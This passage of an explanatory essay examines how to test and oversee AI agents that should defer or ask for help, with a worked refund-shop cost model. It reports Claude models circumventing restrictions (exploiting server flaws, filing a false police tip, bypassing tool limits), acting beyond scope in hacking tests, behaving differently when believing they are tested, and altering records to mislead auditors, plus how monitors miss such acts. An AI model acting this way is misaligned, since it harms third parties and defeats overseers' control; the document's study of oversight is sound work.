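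Comparing a method with random asking at a single rate of requests may mislead, since the method can win at one rate and lose at another. The CoinRun team therefore varied each method's threshold and compared it with random asking across a range of rates. Another useful baseline is the number of steps the agent has taken so far. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat this baseline, so confidence that seems to show an agent knows it is in trouble may only reflect how long it has worked.

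A test should count a deferral only if it comes before the harm. Otherwise, it would give full credit to the agents that cancelled a flight and then pointed out the contradiction in their instructions. Lin and colleagues note that a confidence score at the final step comes too late to guide the run.

Testers also have to check what the helper did with each case. Suppose the reviewer corrects 70% of the 80 faulty refunds and wrongly overturns 2% of the 495 sound ones. The reviewer then misses 24 errors and adds about 10, on top of the 20 the agent already missed. That leaves about 54 errors, down from 100, whereas a perfect reviewer would have left 20. The helpers in HiL-Bench and CoinRun were reliable by design, so neither experiment measures how many errors an ordinary reviewer would miss or introduce.

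### What Claude did when it couldn't finish a task

A test should include the kinds of situations in which real systems have failed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude could not complete a task as given and worked "around a restriction instead of stopping", a behavior Anthropic calls persistence.

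The report groups the cases into four categories. Claude exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past a limit in one of its tools. A Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, gives some details. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview needed a public analysis tool hosted by a university. When the tool returned an error, the model used a flaw in the university's server to run the calculation there. In another case, a practice form wouldn't open, so the model went to the real one. The refund agent would be doing something similar if it looked for another way to pay after the payment system rejected a refund.

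The best-known case began on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. It sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. But the agents in them acted when they should have stopped or asked, and the company connects this to the training reward. As Park summarises it, training environments sometimes reward a model for finding a loophole, and the model may then apply elsewhere what it learned. Anthropic also thinks clearer task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures, but acknowledges that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

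Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these examples because they are all failures. A run in which Claude met an obstacle and stopped would not have been listed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) does give the total number of runs, for hacking tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking.

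Monitoring of broader use gives a much lower figure. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which automated monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs). The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, but they don't contradict each other, because they come from different models, a run contains many completions, and a hacking test presents far more temptations than ordinary work. The monitoring figure also leaves out anything the monitor missed. A developer can't use either rate to estimate the other.

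The rate at which a deployed agent hands over control doesn't show how many of the handovers were warranted. The customer-support agent that Stoianov and colleagues deployed closed 84.4% of conversations unaided, so human operators took part in the other 15.6%. If 1% of cases were failures, an agent with that handover rate could catch all of them or none.

### An agent that behaves differently in tests

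Even a well-designed test assumes that the agent will behave the same way in use. An agent with aims of its own might report confidence it doesn't have, or defer only when it believes it is being tested. Suppose it defers on 80% of reward failures when it believes it is being tested and on 20% otherwise. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see it defer on 74% of failures. If it mistakes 5% of real cases for tests, it will defer on 23% of failures in use. Running more tests would make the 74% estimate more precise but would not reveal the lower rate in use.

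Some evidence suggests that an agent's behaviour can vary with whether it believes it is being tested. In experiments on agentic misalignment, Anthropic told Claude to assess whether it was in a test before acting. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because whatever made a scenario seem real might also have affected the behaviour directly. At the time, Anthropic had seen no evidence of such misalignment in real deployments.

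In a later follow-up, Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original tests, in which models had resorted to blackmail. But good results on old scenarios are weaker evidence than good results on new ones. The follow-up also describes other failures, including agents that altered records or mislabelled transcripts in ways that would mislead an auditor who relied on them.

A more controlled method is to change the evidence that a situation is real and leave everything else the same. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. In some of the incidents, the models tried to stop the task. Anthropic then edited a transcript to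 add stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that real harm was more likely but attacked anyway, so mistaking reality for a test can't fully explain what it did.

Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, but replies that asking for help is part of training, including any training after release, and not a monitoring system for catching a hostile agent. The aim is to produce an agent that is uncertain about its true objective and so has a reason to ask.

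That reasonably explains the method's purpose, but it doesn't help someone assess a finished agent. An assessor can't tell from the agent's requests for help whether the training worked, because failed training would make those requests unreliable. Plaut also describes the change from supervised to unsupervised work as a critical kind of distribution shift. Testers can hold out subscriptions or a new refund window, but they can't fully reproduce the absence of supervision, because testing is a form of supervision. They also can't settle the question by reading the agent's written reasoning, which Plaut notes could look harmless even while the agent planned to deceive them.

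### What a proof has to assume

A mathematical proof could cover situations that nobody has tested, but only for agents that satisfy its assumptions. Nayebi's proof that an agent will always wait for its overseer requires five separate scores with suitable weights. The refund agent was trained on a single predicted rating, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Nayebi also proves that no single reward can satisfy all the standard criteria for corrigibility across a broad class of environments. In these environments, the agent can shut down, tamper with its own reward, or reach states that people consider catastrophic but that receive a positive reward.

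When an agent has to learn the five scores, the guarantee for a single round is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$$

Failure means acting or shutting down without waiting, lying, or doing something hard to reverse. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned total score in any situation, $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how far the agent's choices fall short of the best available, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With weights of 12, 8, 7, 6 and 1, a task payoff of at most 1, and a caution score that falls by at least 0.5 whenever an action is hard to reverse, C is about 1.67. If planning is perfect and the largest error is 0.01, the chance of failure is below 7%. If the largest error is 0.15, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing, even though the deference score alone can move the total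 by 24 points. Larger weights widen the gaps, but they also magnify errors in the learned scores.

Nayebi also shows that people benefit from this agent, but this result depends on a vigilant overseer, and a reviewer working through 495 unnecessary deferrals may not stay vigilant.

Nayebi also considers an agent that an attacker has modified. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate the criteria. The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, in every case, whether a given program will ever finish running (the halting problem). Checking becomes feasible over a fixed number of steps, and a developer could prove the result to outsiders without revealing private details of the system, but the proof wouldn't cover any later steps.

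### Checks that don't rely on the agent

Since tests can mislead and proofs depend on their assumptions, a deployed agent still needs checks that work even if it never reports uncertainty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a testing environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

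Such classifiers can also produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose one completion in 10,000 circumvents a restriction, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A million completions would produce 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Ending a thousand harmless tasks may be acceptable in a testing environment, but a shop with waiting customers might prefer to pause flagged tasks for review.

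Searching records afterwards can find what a live check misses, though the search can have gaps too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three of the four break-ins. The AI agent used for that search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the fourth break-in, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But a reviewer from the same family of models as the agents it reviews could share some of their blind spots.

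People outside the company can also notice problems. According to Park, the operator of a link-shortening service reported that Claude was using it, although Anthropic had already found the behaviour internally. But when the police site's spam filter stopped the false tip, nobody realised where it had come from.

For the refund agent, staff should draw the audit sample from the payment system's records, not from the agent's own log. The sample should include claims the agent settled with high confidence, and staff should compare the money paid with the shop's rules before reading the agent's explanation.

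## Which method catches which failure, and what does each cost?

The cheapest method depends on which failures the shop actually has. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 claims in a month and each wrong decision costs the shop $200. These figures, and the rest in this example, are invented:

| Claims | Number | Agent is wrong | Agent flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, such as software subscriptions | 100 | 60 | 80 |
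| Reward is confidently wrong, such as parcel refunds outside the rules | 200 | 200 | 4 |
| All others | 9,700 | 0 | 291 |
| Total | 10,000 | 260 | 375 |

Among the novel claims, the agent is as likely to flag a right decision as a wrong one, so it flags 80% of the 60 errors, or 48. It also flags 4 confident errors, so it flags 52 errors in total and misses 208. A review or an audit costs $10, and an abstention costs $15 in delay and lost goodwill. For now, I assume that staff never make mistakes and that an abstention never ends in a wrong refund.

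| Method | Working | Cost that month |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 260 × $200 | $52,000 |
| Ask about flagged claims | 375 × $10 + 208 × $200 | $45,350 |
| Abstain on flagged claims | 375 × $15 + 208 × $200 | $47,225 |
| Audit 200 random claims | 200 × $10 + 260 × $200 | $54,000 |

Asking saves a net $6,650, all of it from the novel claims. The 80 reviews of novel claims cost $800 and prevent $9,600 of losses, while the other 295 reviews cost $2,950 and prevent only $800. An agent that asked only about novel claims would reduce the total to $43,200.

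The audit looks like the worst choice, because it adds $2,000 and comes after the money has gone. But a random 200 claims have a 98% chance of including at least one confident error (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), and include four on average. Suppose staff trace these errors to the star ratings and developers repair the reward, so that the agent gets all 200 of those claims right and flags 3% of them. Next month it flags 80 novel claims and 297 others, and 12 errors get through. With asking and audits together, the shop pays

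$$377 \times \$10 + 12 \times \$200 + 200 \times \$10 = \$8{,}170$$

Asking alone would have cost another $45,350. The repair also costs money, but it saves $39,180 a month, so the $2,000 audit is worth doing if it has more than about a 5% chance of leading to a repair.

With these numbers, the reviews also find four confident errors, but only because the agent flags 2% of all such errors. If it flagged none, the reviews would find none, and the audit would find as many as before.

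### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose the shop can't recover a wrong payment, and each one costs $2,000. Asking about flagged claims now costs $419,750, and an audit finds the problem only after $520,000 of losses. Checking before payment is therefore better, but the agent's own doubts are no longer enough to decide which claims to check. Having staff review all 10,000 claims before payment would cost $100,000. If the reviewers make no errors, this is cheaper than relying on the agent's flags once a mistake costs more than about $463.

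The check must also be outside the agent. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required verifier was missing. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, sorts an agent's actions by how reversible they are. It credits human oversight only if the reviewer can block or reverse the action and someone has measured the oversight with planted errors at a realistic workload.

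Having to approve every action may wear reviewers out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 50 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions in the test, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when the reviewer saw only 72% of the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, so the result is a reason to test reviewers but doesn't show how many claims they can handle.

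Suppose wrong refunds cost $200 again, but the shop has to wait a year for the outcomes that an audit needs. In the original example, asking plus audits costs $137,220 over twelve months, because the repair comes after the first month. If audits can't start until the year is over, the shop has only asking, which costs $544,200. The delay favours asking, since a reviewer can judge a claim the same day. The reviewer can also judge a random sample of confident decisions that quickly, so the shop should start there while it waits for the outcomes.

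The last change is to use a reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the agent. Asking then costs $55,750, which is the original $52,000 plus $3,750 for reviews that change nothing. Abstaining still costs $47,225, so it is the better choice if waiting is safe and better evidence will arrive. Asking costs less than abstaining only if reviewers correct more than about 82% of the errors the agent flags. Audits by the same reviewers would also fail unless the outcome reveals something they couldn't see at the time, such as a customer writing in again.

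In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how much the reliability of deferral depends on the reviewer. They had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patients' medical records, and sent the answers with low stated confidence to a reviewer they assumed was right 90% of the time. No policy in the study could then be more than 90% reliable, because every system was right less than 90% of the time even on the answers it was most confident about. By their calculation, to reach 76% reliability with statistical confidence on new cases, Claude Sonnet 5 needed a reviewer who was right 68% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Luna needed one who was right 89% of the time.

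The cost of review also depends on how well the agent's confidence predicts whether it is right. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate in the same study, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach the 76% target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and the only policy that met the target sent every case to a person. Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The shop therefore can't use accuracy to choose the agent that needs the least supervision.

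### What each method catches

Asking and abstaining start from the same signal, so they catch mostly the same failures. They differ in what happens next.

| Failure | Asking when unsure | Abstaining when unsure | Random outcome audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar claims | Catches many before payment | Avoids the same errors, if waiting is safe | Find common kinds, after payment |
| Too much optimisation | Catches some, if the overrated actions look unusual | Avoids the same errors | Find it, if staff ignore the reward's score |
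| Feedback the agent can influence | Seldom catches it, because sounding sure earns better ratings | Seldom avoids it | Find it, if staff check facts the agent can't change |
| Wrong goal learned from a correct reward | Catches some, as in CoinRun | Avoids some, if the agent stops in time | Find it once the goals come apart in use |
| Changed rules or wishes | Misses it, unless someone tells the agent | Misses it | Find it, if staff apply the current rules |
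| Mistake that reviewers share | Misses it | Avoids it while the claim stays open | Find it only if the outcome reveals it |

No study seems to have tested all three methods on the same agent and the same failures. The survey *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) finds that some studies measure whether agents stop and others measure the harm agents do outside their task, but none measures both.

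The closest comparison comes from Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*. In their method, an expert reviews every decision whose confidence is below a threshold, plus a random share γ of the rest. The expert corrects any error before the decision becomes final, so this is asking combined with random spot checks. The aim is to let no more than a share α of all errors escape review. The threshold moves only when the expert finds an error:

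- An error found by a spot check raises the threshold by η(1 − γ − α)/γ.
- An error found below the threshold lowers it by ηα.

η sets the step size. With α = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, one error among the confident decisions raises the threshold by 0.14, and each error below the threshold lowers it by 0.004, so a single confident error leads to many more reviews. Gibbs and colleagues prove that after n errors, the expected share of errors that escape review is within (1/η + 1/γ)/n of α, however badly calibrated the confidence is. At 260 errors a month, that margin is 23 percentage points after one month and about 2 after a year.

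In tests on safety screening, interview coding and data labelling, this method and two refinements of it generally needed fewer reviews than purely random review for about the same share of missed errors. Confidence was informative in these tests. In one safety test, the judge's average confidence that a response was safe was 0.83 for safe responses and 0.05 for unsafe ones.

The refund agent's confident errors are much harder to catch. To catch 80% of its 260 errors, staff would have to review all 100 novel claims and about 74% of the others, or roughly 7,400 in all. Random review would take 8,000. Either would cost more than the $52,000 lost to the errors. Similarly, a theorem in the same paper shows that if errors occur even at the highest confidence level, no method is guaranteed to beat random review when cases arrive in the worst possible order. The shop is better off using a small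 sample to find and fix the cause of the confident errors than trying to catch them one at a time.

*Proxy Confidence* (2026) also found that confidence is more useful on some tasks than others. With one review per run, choosing the tool call with the lowest confidence fixed a planted error 92% of the time on one dataset and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% when choosing a call at random. On a third dataset, AppWorld, where the team used the confidence scores differently, the scores did no better than random numbers.

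### A rule for combining them

The shop can combine the methods as follows:

1. The agent asks before deciding a novel claim, whenever a review costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent. Staff approve any payment too large or too final to risk, however confident the agent is.
2. If nobody can answer in time and waiting is safe, the agent leaves the claim open and tells the customer.
3. Staff audit a random sample of all decisions every month, including the confident ones.
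4. If an audit reaches a limit set in advance, the payment system withdraws the agent's authority to pay that type of claim without approval.

Staff can also pick suspicious cases to check, as long as they keep those separate from the random sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives auditors wide discretion over what to check but recommends choosing a portion at random so that they can track trends. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes random review during training. The draw happens after the answer is fixed and is hidden from the models. This review might catch errors even if the model that is supposed to flag them never does.

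Utah is trying a similar combination with AI systems that renew prescriptions. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic's system turns patients away if it can't verify their identity or prescription, and passes complex or contradictory cases to a doctor. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, check renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they are sent, and then review 5–10% of renewals each month. TechTarget reported that in early results the system passed 28% of cases to a doctor, compared with under 4% for the invented refund agent. In October, Utah approved a pilot for new acne prescriptions that also has three stages of review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

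In a separate Utah pilot, the company Legion runs a system that renews psychiatric medication. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the system to agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before it moves to random monthly checks. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. These limits control how the system gains authority. Doctronic's agreement sets no numerical limit for taking authority away. The state can end that agreement at any time, or void it if the company breaks its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix the problem.

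The refund shop could set its limit at two wrong decisions in a monthly sample of 200. Before the repair, when 208 errors a month get past the agent's questions, the sample would have a 92% chance of reaching the limit in the first month and a more than 99% chance within two months. After the repair, with 12 errors a month left, the sample would still reach the limit by chance in about 2.5% of months, or once every three or four years. A single payment to the wrong account could be serious enough to reach the limit by itself. The shop should set these numbers before seeing any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain the errors away.

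Withdrawing all of the agent's authority would be a mistake here, because approving 10,000 claims by hand costs $100,000 a month, far more than the errors do. Suppose the wrong refunds in the sample are all for late parcels, and the shop gets 1,000 such claims a month, including all 200 confident errors. Until the developers repair the reward, approving only those claims by hand costs $10,000 a month and prevents about $39,000 of losses.

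A limit of this kind can stop only errors that come after it takes effect. When *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed a preset rule for withdrawing authority on recorded agent runs, most violations came before the rule took effect. The shop still needs approval beforehand for payments it can't recover.
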